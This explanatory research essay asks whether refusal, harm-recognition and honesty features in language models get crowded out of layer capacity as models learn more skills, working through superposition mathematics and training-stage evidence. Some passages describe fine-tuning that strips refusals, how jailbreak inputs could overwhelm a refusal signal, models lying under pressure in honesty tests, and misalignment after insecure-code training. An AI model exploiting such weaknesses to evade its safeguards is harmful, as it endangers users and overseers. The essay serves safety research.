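# Do safety-relevant features get crowded out as language models learn more skills?

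## Background: how models store features and how they are trained to be safe

Large language models represent properties of a text, such as its language, its topic or whether it asks for something dangerous, as patterns in long lists of numbers. They represent many more properties than the lists have entries, so the patterns overlap and share room. Crowding out is the hypothesis that as developers train a model on more skills, the patterns for refusal, harmlessness and honesty lose some of their room to patterns for the new skills, and the model becomes worse at using the safety patterns. Refusal means turning down a harmful request. Harmlessness is broader and covers everything a model does to avoid helping with harm. Honesty means not asserting what the model treats as false.

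Crowding out is plausible partly because safety makes up so little of training. Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, is one of the few model families with published data for every training stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) lists about 2.27 million prompts for the stage in which the smaller reasoning model first learns to answer requests, and about 90,000 of them (4%) concern safety. In the next stage, about 6% of the 200,000 prompts concern safety. The last stage covers mathematics, code, instruction following and general chat, with no safety category. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts these stages at 45 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) for the Olmo 3 family, compared with 5.93 trillion in the initial training.

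Meanwhile, models are being trained in more and more skills. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, has eight stages after the initial training. The first teaches a broad mix of abilities, the next three add reasoning, coding and instruction following, and three more teach the model to act as an agent that uses tools, writes software and searches. The last stage targets the general quality of its answers. In *Turing LLM Post-Training* (2026), mathematics and code make up about half of 5.27 million examples, and there are also separate training runs for code, instruction following, mathematics and agents.

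None of this establishes that crowding out happens. Features learned from a small share of the training examples don't necessarily take up a small share of the model's capacity, and we can't tell from a training recipe how much capacity a new skill uses. To find out, we have to look at how models store features.

### Features as directions

A language model turns each token of its input into a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers, each of which adds its own contribution. The numbers at any point in the stack are the model's activations. The length of the list is the layer's width, or number of dimensions, and is typically around four thousand in a model with eight billion parameters (adjustable weights). The two main parts of a layer are attention, which brings in information from other tokens, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which then transforms each token's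 list separately.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of being written in French. One can picture four thousand activations as an arrow in a space of four thousand dimensions, and researchers usually assume that a feature corresponds to a direction in that space. A French text pushes the activations along the "French" direction, and a later layer can detect French by measuring how far they extend that way. Because arrows add up, several features can be present at once. For example, a French text about a dog pushes the activations along both the French direction and a "dog" direction.

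Researchers often find that a single entry in the list, or neuron, stands for more than one feature. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) describes neurons that respond to several unrelated things, such as pictures of cats and pictures of cars. These neurons are called polysemantic, and the leading explanation for them is superposition.

### Sparsity and superposition

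When two directions are perpendicular, moving along one doesn't change the reading along the other. But a space has only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions, so a network with more features than dimensions has to store some of them in directions that overlap, meaning they are not perpendicular. Storing features in overlapping directions that later layers can still read is called superposition. This overlap causes interference. For example, if the French direction leans slightly towards the dog direction, an English sentence about a dog will register as very faintly French.

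Sparsity limits interference between overlapping features. A feature is sparse if it is absent from most inputs, as French is from most text. Sparse features seldom appear together, so they seldom interfere, and the network can filter out a faint false signal by treating small values as zero. Spaces with thousands of dimensions also have room for a vast number of almost perpendicular directions. But when many overlapping features are active on the same input, their false signals can add up. The number of features alone is therefore weak evidence of crowding out. It also matters how closely the new features' directions align with the old ones, and how often both are active together.

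The standard account comes from *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022). They trained very small networks on artificial data in which they knew every feature in advance, so they could watch superposition appear. They did not present the idea as new, since earlier interpretability work had speculated about it, mathematicians had long studied how to recover a sparse signal from few measurements, and neuroscientists had described codes that spread one item over many cells. Later researchers drew on this work to express a feature's share of room as a number between 0 and 1, called its capacity. Elhage and colleagues also wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Nobody has a list of the features in a real model, so researchers have to estimate them, most often with a second network called a sparse autoencoder.

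The idea that each feature has one direction is an assumption, known as the linear representation hypothesis. We might expect it to hold because networks consist mostly of linear operations and a layer can pick out a direction in a single step. But *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong version, in which every feature is a direction, from a weak one, in which some are, and collects counterexamples to the strong version. Some language models place the days of the week around a circle, some place numbers along a spiral, and one kind of small network stores a token's position in nested shells. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong version "almost certainly false" for current types of models.

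Researchers have found usable directions for refusal and truthfulness, among other features, so it is reasonable to assume that much of what matters to safety is represented as directions. The assumption still needs checking each time because, as Lee and colleagues point out, evidence that one feature is a direction in one model does not carry over to other features or models.

### The stages of training

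Language models are first pretrained to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text, mostly from the web. The resulting base model has learned a great deal about language and the world, including what people regard as dangerous or wrong, but it continues text and does not reliably behave as an assistant. Many developers now add a shorter period of midtraining on selected data, much of it mathematics and code. The remaining training is called post-training and usually has three parts.

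In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on prompts paired with good answers, and it learns to produce similar answers. For safety, they include harmful requests paired with refusals.

Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better and one worse. The model learns to make the better answer more likely relative to the worse one. Developers first used this stage mainly to align models with human judgements of what is helpful and harmless. They still use it partly for that, but now use it for other purposes too. For the reasoning version of Olmo 3, for example, Ettinger and colleagues took the better answer from a large model and the worse one from a much smaller model to improve its reasoning.

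In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers instead of learning from example answers. A grader scores them, and training shifts the model towards answers that score well. In mathematics, the grader can compare the result with a known solution, and in programming, it can run the code against tests. For open conversation, the grader is often another language model. In an older variant, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from a model of human preferences, which can reward harmlessness among other things.

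Models learn to refuse harmful requests mostly during supervised fine-tuning and preference training. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey et al., 2026) tested the published Olmo 3 checkpoints in order and found that harmful answers fell most at the supervised fine-tuning stage. But *SafeEvo* (2026) reports that base models occasionally refuse harmful requests even without post-training, presumably because the web contains refusals.

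Recognising a harmful prompt is different from refusing it, and models seem to learn most of that recognition in pretraining. In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, Weng, He and colleagues (2026) compared 18 base models with their post-trained versions. To test recognition, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses only a model's activations, to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. To test refusal, they measured how far each part of each layer pushed the model towards words that begin a refusal and away from words that begin a compliant answer. The probe already worked on the base models, and post-training did not systematically improve its performance. Post-training did strengthen the push towards refusal on harmful prompts in all 18 pairs, most of all in the MLPs of the late layers.

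A probe shows that information is present in a model, but the model may not use it, so Shi and colleagues rank probing near the bottom of their scale of evidence. Even so, the result divides the crowding-out question in two. The model learns features for recognising harm from trillions of tokens, then learns to connect them to refusal from a small amount of later data. New skills might affect the features without affecting that connection, or the reverse.

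It is harder to say which stage of training produces honesty. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) found that the direction separating statements a model treats as true from those it treats as false was nearly the same before and after post-training, while the refusal direction changed. So models appear to learn to separate true from false during pretraining. Post-training affects whether a model says what it treats as true, but less directly than it affects refusal. For instance, the Olmo 3 data lists have a category for safety but none for honesty.

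Some developers depart from this order. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, add refusals, rewritten versions of harmful web pages, and moral education texts to the pretraining data. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) places safety training before supervised fine-tuning and tests whether the effect survives later fine-tuning without safety examples.

### How researchers measure safety behaviour

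The most common measure is the harmful compliance rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers. Researchers collect the model's responses to a fixed set of these requests, and a judge, usually another language model, decides which responses give real help. Many papers call this rate the attack success rate, especially when the requests include jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a refusal.

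The figure depends on the choice of requests, the judge and the settings under which the model runs, and Latif and colleagues warn that absolute rates from different judges are not interchangeable. Reasoning models are harder to score because they write out a chain of thought before they answer, and the chain may contain usable instructions even when the final answer is a refusal. Latif and colleagues therefore score the final answer alone and, separately, count any response with harmful help in either the chain or the answer. They also report how often a model gave a final answer, because a response that breaks off halfway is not a refusal.

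A model could get a perfect score on this measure by refusing everything, so a second measure counts refusals of harmless requests. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) attributes these refusals to safety training, in which the model learns to refuse in response to the innocent wording in harmful prompts as well as the dangerous part. A question about how to kill a process on a computer can then trigger a refusal. Together, the two measures help explain changes in a model's behavior after further training. If the model answers more harmful requests and also refuses fewer harmless ones, it may have become more willing to answer anything. If it answers more harmful requests but refuses as many harmless ones as before, it has become worse at telling them apart, which is closer to what losing a harm-recognition feature would look like.

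A test of honesty has to measure a model's beliefs as well as its statements. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, start from a checkable fact, such as the US poverty rate in a given year. They ask the model about it three times in a neutral way, adding indirect questions when the answer is yes or no. They treat a consistent answer as the model's belief, without claiming anything about what goes on in a mind. A separate prompt then puts the model in a situation where a falsehood would be convenient, such as drafting a press statement. A statement that contradicts the belief counts as a lie, but an evasive one does not. A language model classifies the statements, and it agreed with human labels in 86.4% of the cases checked by hand.

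Older tests that papers cite as evidence of honesty often measure something else. TruthfulQA, the best known, checks whether a model repeats common misconceptions, so a model can score higher by learning more facts while remaining just as ready to lie. This is a particular problem when studying a model that keeps learning, because its growing knowledge could hide a loss of honesty.

### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

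Much of the evidence on how safety behaviour weakens comes from experiments that train a finished model a little further, often on data with no harmful content (harmless fine-tuning). Researchers use either full fine-tuning, which allows every weight in the model to change, or low-rank adaptation, which *LoRA* (2021) introduced. Low-rank adaptation freezes the original weights and trains pairs of thin matrices, adding the product of each pair to a large weight matrix in the model. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, this cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of up to 10,000.

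The rank of the addition limits how many independent directions each matrix can change in, but not how far it can move along them, so a LoRA run with few parameters can still alter behaviour a great deal. According to Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, LoRA falls behind full fine-tuning when a dataset is too large for the added matrices to store, but datasets of the usual post-training size mostly fit.

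The original recommendation for LoRA was to adapt only the attention matrices, but more recent practice is to adapt every layer's MLP as well. Adapting only the attention matrices leaves the MLP weights unchanged, including those that contribute most to refusals according to evidence from Weng and colleagues, but it still changes the activations that reach them. Because LoRA keeps the original weights, removing the addition restores the earlier model, whereas full fine-tuning overwrites those weights, so restoring the earlier model requires a saved copy.

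## What it would mean for a safety feature to be crowded out

To find out whether a safety feature has lost room, we need a way to measure how much room it has. The usual measure represents each feature's direction as an arrow. The arrow's length is the feature's strength, which is how far the activations move when the feature is present.

### Capacity

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, expressed this as a formula. The capacity of feature i, whose arrow is wᵢ, is

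Cᵢ = |wᵢ|⁴ / Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²

Here |wᵢ| is the length of feature i's arrow. The dot product wᵢ · wⱼ multiplies the lengths of two arrows by the cosine of the angle between them, so it is zero for perpendicular arrows. The sum covers every feature in the layer, including feature i, whose own term equals the numerator. The other terms are interference, so capacity is 1 for a feature with no interference and falls towards 0 as interference grows. Because the formula squares each dot product, an arrow pointing the opposite way reduces feature i's capacity as much as one of the same length pointing the same way. Elhage and colleagues had already defined an equivalent quantity called feature dimensionality.

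Capacity also has a statistical meaning. Suppose the features vary independently and by equal amounts, and we read feature i by measuring how far the activations extend along its arrow. Its capacity is then the share of the reading's variation that comes from feature i itself. At a capacity of 0.8, the other features cause the remaining 20%.

Scherlis and colleagues proved that the capacities of all the features in a layer add up to no more than the layer's width. Their proof lists, for each feature, how strongly its reading responds to every feature in the layer. A perfect list would have a 1 for the feature itself and a 0 for all the others, and capacity is the squared cosine of the angle between the actual list and the perfect one. Suppose a layer has 1,000 features but only 100 dimensions. Each list then has 1,000 entries, but all the actual lists lie in a 100-dimensional subspace. The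 1,000 perfect lists are perpendicular to one another, so they can't all be close to that subspace. Their squared cosines with the nearest lists in it add up to exactly 100. The actual lists can't be any closer to the perfect ones than these nearest lists are, so the capacities add up to at most 100.

The total equals the width only when the arrows within each overlapping group are spread evenly enough; otherwise it is less. A feature can therefore lose capacity without other features gaining the same amount.

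### Overlap and fading

Suppose a two-dimensional layer stores a refusal feature and one skill as arrows of length 1 at right angles, so each has capacity 1. Training then adds a second skill, and the three arrows spread out evenly, 120 degrees apart. The squared cosine of 120 degrees is 0.25, so each skill adds 0.25 to the denominator, and the refusal feature's capacity falls to 1 / (1 + 0.25 + 0.25), or 2/3. With five evenly spread features, the two nearest arrows are 72 degrees from the refusal feature and add about 0.095 each. The other two are 144 degrees away and add about 0.655 each, which lowers the capacity to 2/5.

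Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, call this kind of loss overlap. They study continual learning, in which a network learns one task after another, and they trace forgetting to features' arrows turning or changing length. Overlap grows when one feature's arrow turns towards another's, and both features lose capacity. The refusal feature can therefore lose capacity even if its own arrow doesn't move, because a skill's arrow has turned towards it.

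The other way a feature can lose capacity is by fading, or becoming weaker relative to the features it overlaps with. For example, if a refusal arrow and one neighbour both have length 1, with a cosine of 0.5 between them, the refusal feature's capacity is 1 / (1 + 0.25), or 0.8. If the refusal arrow's length halves, the numerator and the feature's own term in the denominator both fall from 1 to 0.0625, while the neighbour's term falls only from 0.25 to 0.0625. The refusal feature's capacity is then 0.0625 / 0.125, or 0.5, and the neighbour's rises from 0.8 to about 0.94. Doubling the neighbour's length instead would have lowered the refusal feature's capacity by the same amount, because only relative lengths matter at a given angle. If the two arrows had been perpendicular, neither change would have affected capacity.

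### When lost capacity does no harm

Masip and colleagues write that later layers cannot recover lost capacity. That is true of a linear readout, which measures how far the activations extend in some direction, but networks also contain nonlinear steps that can remove a lot of interference.

Shi and colleagues work through the simplest case, in which two features share a single dimension. Suppose a refusal feature moves the activation to +1 and a cooking feature moves it to −1. Each has capacity 1/2. A ReLU, a common nonlinear step, keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Applying a ReLU to the activation therefore reads the refusal feature, and applying one to the activation with its sign reversed reads the cooking feature. Both readings are exact unless the two features are present together, when they cancel and both appear absent. If each feature is independently active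 on a fraction p of inputs, the ReLU readout recovers 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, or about 99% for features active 1% of the time. The best linear readout recovers only half, however rare the features are.

This result depends on how often the two features occur together. If refusal shared its dimension with a chemistry feature instead, the readout would work for harmful requests on most subjects but fail for harmful requests about chemistry. The failure would barely change an average over ordinary text, because such requests are rare. In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, training tended to place features that never occurred together in opposite directions and features that always occurred together at right angles, which avoids this problem. But a model can learn which features occur together only if its training data contains those combinations.

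A safety feature is therefore crowded out only if its capacity falls because other features appear or grow stronger, and falls far enough to impair the feature's use.

### How a toy model divides its room

To predict which features would be crowded out, we need to know how training divides capacity among them. Scherlis and colleagues analysed a small network that has fewer dimensions than features and has to compute a weighted sum of the squared feature values. The weights represent the features' importance, so misrepresenting a feature with a large weight adds more to the network's error.

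The network has a fixed amount of capacity to divide among features. In the best division, a little extra capacity would reduce the error by the same amount for every feature that shares dimensions. Otherwise, moving capacity from one of these features to another would reduce the total error. A feature gets a whole dimension if extra capacity reduces the error by more than this common amount all the way up to a capacity of 1. It gets no capacity if extra capacity would reduce the error by less than the common amount even at a capacity of 0. Important features therefore get a dimension each, moderately important ones share dimensions, and unimportant ones are not represented.

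When features are rarer, more of them share dimensions. By the formulas of Scherlis and colleagues, if every feature is active on 10% of inputs, the network drops features with less than about 12% of the importance needed for a whole dimension. That threshold falls to about 1% if every feature is active on 1% of inputs.

The formulas also show what crowding out would look like. In a layer with 100 dimensions and 1,000 extremely rare features, all equally important except refusal, refusal has to be about 10 times as important as each of the others to keep a whole dimension. With 2,000 features, it has to be about 20 times as important. So if refusal is 15 times as important, doubling the number of features lowers its capacity from 1 to about 0.74, even though its importance hasn't changed. Refusal can also lose capacity without any new features. With 1,000 features, its capacity drops to about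 0.5 if its importance falls from 15 to 5 times that of the others.

The general rule holds if extra capacity never increases the error and every possible division of capacity can be produced by some arrangement of arrows. The specific thresholds also require independent features of equal variance, this particular network and error measure, and a kurtosis above 3. Kurtosis measures how much of a quantity's variation comes from occasional large values. It is 3 for a bell curve and high for rare features. At 3 or below, features don't share dimensions, and the most important ones take them all.

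Even when these conditions hold, the formulas describe the best arrangement, which training may not reach. Other networks also divide room between features differently. The network that Elhage and colleagues studied, which has to reconstruct every feature separately, has the same three outcomes. But when Scherlis and colleagues gave it six features and three dimensions, a feature sometimes shared room with others even when it was orders of magnitude more important than any of them. Language models have correlated features and learn in stages, so we can't use these thresholds to predict what happens in them.

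Elhage and colleagues also tested what happens to a feature that is rarer than the rest, as harmful requests are in most training data. They trained small networks to store five equally important features in two dimensions. When each feature was active on 5% of inputs, the arrows representing them formed a regular pentagon. When one feature was rarer, the other arrows moved closer to its arrow. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best network dropped it and stored the remaining four as two opposite pairs. But training did not easily move a network from one arrangement to another, so a network that already stores a rare feature might keep it even after the best arrangement has changed.

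### The argument in four premises

The argument that new skills crowd out safety features rests on four premises:

1. Room is scarce, so features can't all have as much capacity as they need.
2. New skills compete with safety features for that room.
3. Later training gives safety features too little weight to keep their share.
4. The resulting loss of capacity is large enough to change the model's behaviour.

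All four have to be true for a safety feature to be crowded out. If a model has plenty of room, for example, it can learn new skills without taking room from refusal, however little safety data it is trained on.

The first premise is harder to establish than it looks, because a new feature in a wide layer can be nearly perpendicular to the old ones and reduce the capacity of each only slightly. Scarcity then comes from the sum of many tiny overlaps. In a layer with 4,000 dimensions, two randomly chosen directions have an average squared cosine of 1/4,000. By a rough calculation, a feature surrounded by 4,000 others of equal strength in random directions would have a capacity of about 0.5. With 40,000 others, its capacity would be about 0.09, and adding another 4,000 would lower it only to about 0.083. In a layer this crowded, a new skill does serious damage only if it adds a very large number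 of features or if their directions are unusually close to those of the safety features.

The second premise also depends on what a new skill adds. A model that learns to write better code may mostly reuse features from pretraining and so need few new directions. It may still strengthen those features, which would make weaker features that overlap with them fade. The competition also has to affect inputs where the safety feature is needed. Interference from a coding feature will rarely affect refusal unless harmful requests involve code.

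The third premise raises the question of why harmless training would disturb a safety feature at all. Masip and colleagues analysed a simple model in which training adjusts the feature arrows directly. If a feature never appears in the new task's data, training leaves its arrow where it was, unless it uses weight decay, a common setting that steadily shrinks a network's weights and would make unused features fade. Refusal can still lose capacity without its own arrow changing, because capacity also depends on the other arrows. When the new data contains nothing to refuse, interference with refusal never adds to the error, so training does nothing to keep the new features from turning towards its direction. Including some harmful requests in the data would make that interference add to the error.

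Features that are active in the new data but don't help with the new task are at greater risk. Training acts on their arrows, but preserving their capacity doesn't lower the training loss. A harm-recognition feature could be in this position if, for example, it responds to ordinary questions about computer security. In real networks, many features also depend on the same weights, so training can move a feature's arrow even if the feature is never active in the new data.

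The fourth premise connects capacity to behaviour. It needs separate evidence because, as the cooking example shows, a feature can lose half its capacity with almost no effect on a nonlinear readout. Shi and colleagues point out that capacity describes only the arrangement of the arrows, not how accurately later layers can read a feature or whether they use it. To support this premise, researchers would have to show that the model refuses less because the feature lost capacity, for instance by restoring that capacity and checking whether refusals return.

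### Three rival explanations

A model can also become less safe after learning new skills even if its safety features keep all their capacity.

One possibility is what Masip and colleagues call readout misalignment. The layer still stores the feature, but its arrow has turned or changed length, and later layers haven't adapted, so they no longer read it correctly. If the feature has kept its full capacity, adjusting the later layers is enough to restore the behaviour. Masip and colleagues note that in a crowded layer, features may be arranged so that their interference cancels out for a particular readout. If new training disturbs that arrangement, adjusting the readout may not fully restore the behaviour.

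A safety signal could also stay intact but be outweighed by the push towards a different response. Whether a model refuses depends on how strongly it is pushed towards refusing compared with answering. Training on thousands of answered requests could strengthen the push towards answering, while the model still recognises harm and the push towards refusal stays as strong as before.

Overlap between features can contribute to misbehavior without crowding anything out. Shi and colleagues describe an explanation by Minegishi and colleagues for why training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can make a model misbehave in unrelated conversations. Under this explanation, training that strengthens one feature also strengthens features with overlapping directions. Some of those may be harmful, but safety features don't have to lose capacity. In one experiment, they removed the half of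 a training set whose features lay closest to toxic ones. Misaligned outputs fell from 87 to 57, a larger drop than when they removed the same number of examples at random.

The third rival explanation is a change in what training rewards. If the new data rewards answering requests that the model used to refuse, the model will learn to refuse less. This is easy to confuse with crowding out because both can begin with a lack of safety data. But training that rewards compliance would reduce refusals even in a model with unlimited capacity, whereas training that neither rewards nor penalizes refusal would crowd it out only if the model were short of capacity.

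A change in rewards can work through any of the mechanisms above, including fading. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that training on only ten harmful examples weakened an eight-billion-parameter Llama model's activations along its refusal directions. Ten examples can hardly have taught the model enough new skills to fill its layers. The fading of a refusal feature therefore does not by itself show that new skills crowded it out.

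### What each explanation predicts

The four explanations lead to different expectations about what researchers should find inside a model and how the damage should vary.

| Explanation | Probes for the safety feature | Ease of recovery | Number of skills learned | Model width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowding out | Linear probes do worse, even when retrained on the new activations | Hard: the feature needs its room back, perhaps at some cost to newer skills | Damage grows as more skills add or strengthen overlapping features | Wider models lose less from the same training |
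| Readout misalignment | Retrained probes still work; old ones may fail | Easy: later layers need only adjust to the feature's new position or strength | Damage depends on how far the arrows and later layers have shifted, which one skill can cause | No prediction about room, though weights may move less in wider models |
| Another response outweighs the safety signal | Old and retrained probes both work | Easy: a stronger push towards refusal or a weaker push towards answering is enough | Damage depends on how strongly the skills favour answering | No clear effect |
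| Change in what training rewards | Depends on which part of the model changed | Refusals return when training rewards them again | One task is enough if it rewards compliance | Damage occurs at any width |

Probes are the most common test, but they can mislead in both directions. A linear probe can fail on a feature that the network reads well through a nonlinear step, as in the cooking example. It can also succeed without the safety feature, because other features also predict the answer. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) tested probes on models that had lost refusals after fine-tuning on a small number of examples. The researchers trained the probes to separate harmful from harmless prompts before the fine-tuning and applied them unchanged afterwards. Across 72 test conditions, the probes ranked a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one between 75% and 99.5% of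 the time.

This is weak evidence that the safety features survived, because base models without safety training gave figures of 91% to 94%, almost as high as the 95% to 98% for their safety-trained versions. Even a classifier that only saw which words a prompt contained reached about 84%. As in the study by Weng and colleagues, the information the probes detected probably came from pretraining, and we can learn little from it about the features that turn recognition into refusal. The probes' original cut-off between harmful and harmless prompts also stopped working, classifying at most 60% of prompts correctly in 49 of the 72 conditions. Readout misalignment would cause this kind of failure, in which the information is still there but anything that relies on the old cut-off gets the wrong answer.

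Ease of recovery is a better test of crowding out when researchers control which parts of the model they change. If adjusting only the later layers restores refusals, the feature must still be readable, which counts against crowding out. Retraining the whole model is less informative, because the model may relearn the feature in a new direction. Quick recovery also doesn't distinguish readout misalignment from an outweighed signal, since we would expect it in both cases.

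The number of skills is more central to the hypothesis, but it usually rises together with the amount of training and the share of data that rewards compliance. Width is also confounded. If safety features are crowded out, wider models should lose less, but Masip and colleagues note that wide networks often forget less because their weights stay closer to where they started, which would also protect the readouts. A convincing experiment would therefore vary the number of skills and the width together, while keeping the amount of training and the treatment of harmful requests the same. If crowding out occurs, each added skill should do more damage in a narrow model than in a wide one, and the safety features' capacity should fall along with the refusals.

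## How many features a layer can hold

The premise of the argument for crowding out is that a layer's room for features is scarce. This is true in one sense, because the features' capacities add up to no more than the layer's width, so past a certain point every added feature lowers the average capacity. But later layers may still be able to read a feature when the average is low. Whether they can depends on how much the features' directions overlap, and even more on how many features are active at once.

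### The Welch bound

Suppose a layer with m dimensions stores d features, where d is greater than m, and each feature's arrow has length 1. The Welch bound, which dates from 1974, limits how small the worst overlap can be. Ignoring signs, the largest cosine between any two arrows is at least

√[(d − m) / (m(d − 1))]

Shi and colleagues derive the bound from the total overlap. The cosines between all the arrows form a d-by-d table with 1s on its diagonal. Because the arrows lie in m dimensions, at most m of the table's eigenvalues (the factors by which it stretches its principal directions) are nonzero. The eigenvalues add up to d, so the sum of their squares is at least d²/m, which it reaches when m of them equal d/m. That sum also equals the sum of all the squared cosines in the table. Subtracting the d diagonal entries leaves at least d(d − m)/m. Dividing this by the number of remaining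 entries, d(d − 1), gives the lowest possible average squared cosine between different arrows, and the largest squared cosine can't be below the average.

For a layer with 4,096 dimensions, the bound is about 0.012 for 10,000 features and 0.016 for a million. It hardly rises after that because it cannot exceed 1/√m. Between 10,000 and a million features, the highest possible average capacity falls about a hundredfold, from 0.41 to 0.004.

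Both are true because the bound applies to one pair, while capacity depends on the sum over all pairs. If every pair overlapped by exactly the Welch bound, then with 10,000 features, each of the others would add about 0.00014 to the denominator of a feature's capacity, for a total of 1.4. With a million features, each would add about 0.00024, for a total of 243.

### Overlap between random directions

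The Welch bound is a minimum, and a trained network may not come close to it, so random directions are a more cautious benchmark. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and its closest neighbour averages about 0.06 with 10,000 features, 0.08 with a million, and 0.12 with ten trillion. Ten trillion is a generous guess at how many features a language model could have, roughly one for every token of a typical pretraining run.

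A layer's width strongly affects how much its features overlap. Among 100,000 random directions in 768 dimensions, the width of the smallest GPT-2 model, the cosine similarity between a direction and its closest neighbour is about 0.16. Among ten trillion random directions in 8,192 dimensions, it is about 0.08. By this measure, a wide modern model would have less overlap than a small old one even if it stored 100 million times as many features.

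This geometric estimate assumes that each feature has a single direction and that the directions are random. It also includes only interference from the closest neighbour, while on a real input every active feature contributes.

### Interference on a single input

Suppose k other features are active, each with strength 1, and a later layer detects refusal with a linear readout along its direction. The readout is 1 if refusal is active and 0 if it isn't, plus interference equal to the sum of the cosines between refusal and each of the k other features.

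For random directions, each cosine averages zero, because positive and negative values are equally likely. Its square averages 1/m: the squared coordinates of an arrow of length 1 add up to 1, and by symmetry each of the m coordinates has the same expected share. When independent quantities with an average of zero are added, their average squares add too, so the squared interference averages k/m. Its typical size is therefore

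√(k/m)

With 100 active features and 4,096 dimensions, this is 10/64, or about 0.16, compared with a signal of 1. The total number of stored features doesn't appear in the formula, because inactive features contribute nothing.

A feature with a capacity of 0.004 can still stand out when it is present, because capacity describes variation across all inputs, and a rare feature is absent from nearly all of them. If 100 out of a million features are active at a time, each is active on one input in 10,000. It therefore contributes about 0.0001 to the variance of its own reading, while interference contributes about 0.024. The feature's share is 0.4%, which matches its capacity. But on the rare inputs where the feature is present, its signal is more than six times the typical interference.

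Suppose the later layer treats refusal as present whenever the reading exceeds 0.5. If the interference follows a bell curve, the layer will falsely detect refusal in about 0.07% of the inputs where it is absent, and miss it about as often where it is present. Increasing the number of stored features from 10,000 to a million changes neither rate if 100 are still active at a time. Doubling the active features to 200 raises both rates to about 1.2%.

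Storing more skills therefore matters mainly if it makes more features active together. Skills that shape every answer, such as a style of reasoning or a habit of planning tool calls, could interfere with refusal more than a specialised skill such as organic chemistry, because their features would be active at the same time as the refusal features.

Interference depends on the strength of the features as well as their number. It grows with the square root of the sum of their squared strengths, so one feature ten times as strong as the others adds as much as 100 of them. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, estimated feature strengths in a four-billion-parameter Qwen model and found that they fall steeply from a few very large values. A handful of strong features may therefore cause most of the interference.

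### Reading every feature at once

The total number of features does matter if the network has to read all of them correctly. An error rate of 0.07% across a million features means about 700 false detections on each input, alongside 100 real ones. Vompa proved how much width is enough to avoid this when directions are random. Ignoring other noise, all d readings are within ε of their true values with a probability of at least 1 − δ if

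m ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2d/δ)

For 100 active features, a tolerance of 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, this comes to about 11,600 dimensions for 10,000 features and 15,300 for a million. The required width grows by only about a third when the total number of features grows a hundredfold, but it doubles when the number of active features doubles. In simulations with up to 4,096 random directions, the bell-curve estimate closely matched the failure rate when failures were rare.

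Vompa's guarantee covers a typical set of active features. Some sets cause far more interference because their overlaps with a feature all have the same sign, so they add up instead of partly cancelling. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) proved that a layer width of about k² log d is enough for one fixed linear readout to recover every combination of up to k active features. They also proved that no arrangement of directions allows this with a width below (k²/log k) log(d/k), up to a constant factor.

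The first result holds because k overlaps, each smaller than ε/k, can't add up to more than ε, even if they all have the same sign. Random directions are very likely to meet this condition if the layer is wide enough. With the same 100 features active out of a million, the construction in the proof needs over two million dimensions, compared with about 15,000 in Vompa's typical case.

To prove the second result, Garg and colleagues show that if a layer is too narrow, any sufficiently large group of features contains a pair that interfere by more than ε/k. This implies that there are enough such pairs for at least one feature to interfere this strongly with 2k others. At least k of these shift its reading in the same direction, so an input that activates k of them produces an error larger than ε.

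Adding a threshold and a ReLU to the readout doesn't help, because these steps never reverse the order of two readings. A decoder that searches for the smallest set of features consistent with the activations needs a width of only about k log(d/k). Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, can run such searches over several layers, but Vompa writes that it is unknown how far language models do so.

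The worst case matters for safety because people who write jailbreaks look for unusual inputs that defeat refusal. The number of stored features has some effect on this worst case. Suppose an attacker could activate the 100 features that point most strongly against refusal. A rough calculation for random directions in 4,096 dimensions suggests that these features would lower the refusal reading by about 4 if the layer stored 10,000 features, and by about 6 if it stored a million. Either drop would overwhelm a refusal signal of 1, so the layer is vulnerable well before it stores a million features. But there may be no real text that activates an arbitrary set of features, which would make such an attack harder.

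### Computing with features takes more room

Layers also compute new features from old ones. For example, a model might recognise a dangerous request by combining a feature for text that asks for instructions with one for text about explosives. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, studied networks that compute many such combinations in parallel, with both inputs and outputs in superposition. If only a few features are active at a time, storing F output features takes as few as log F dimensions, up to a constant factor, but computing them takes at least about √(F log F) neurons.

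The proof counts how much information the weights must hold. Each output depends on a particular pair of inputs, and specifying the pairs for all F outputs takes about F log F bits. A layer that connects n neurons to n others has n² weights. If each weight holds a fixed number of bits, n² must be at least about F log F, so n neurons can compute at most about n²/log n features. For 4,096 neurons, that is on the order of a million features, ignoring constant factors. Adler and Shavit also constructed networks that come close to this limit.

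Shi and colleagues point out that the limit applies to an architecture that can compute any list of combinations, given suitable weights. A network built for one particular list may need fewer neurons. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) constructs deep networks of width n that can emulate logical circuits of width n^1.5, up to logarithmic factors, as long as few of the circuit's features are active at once.

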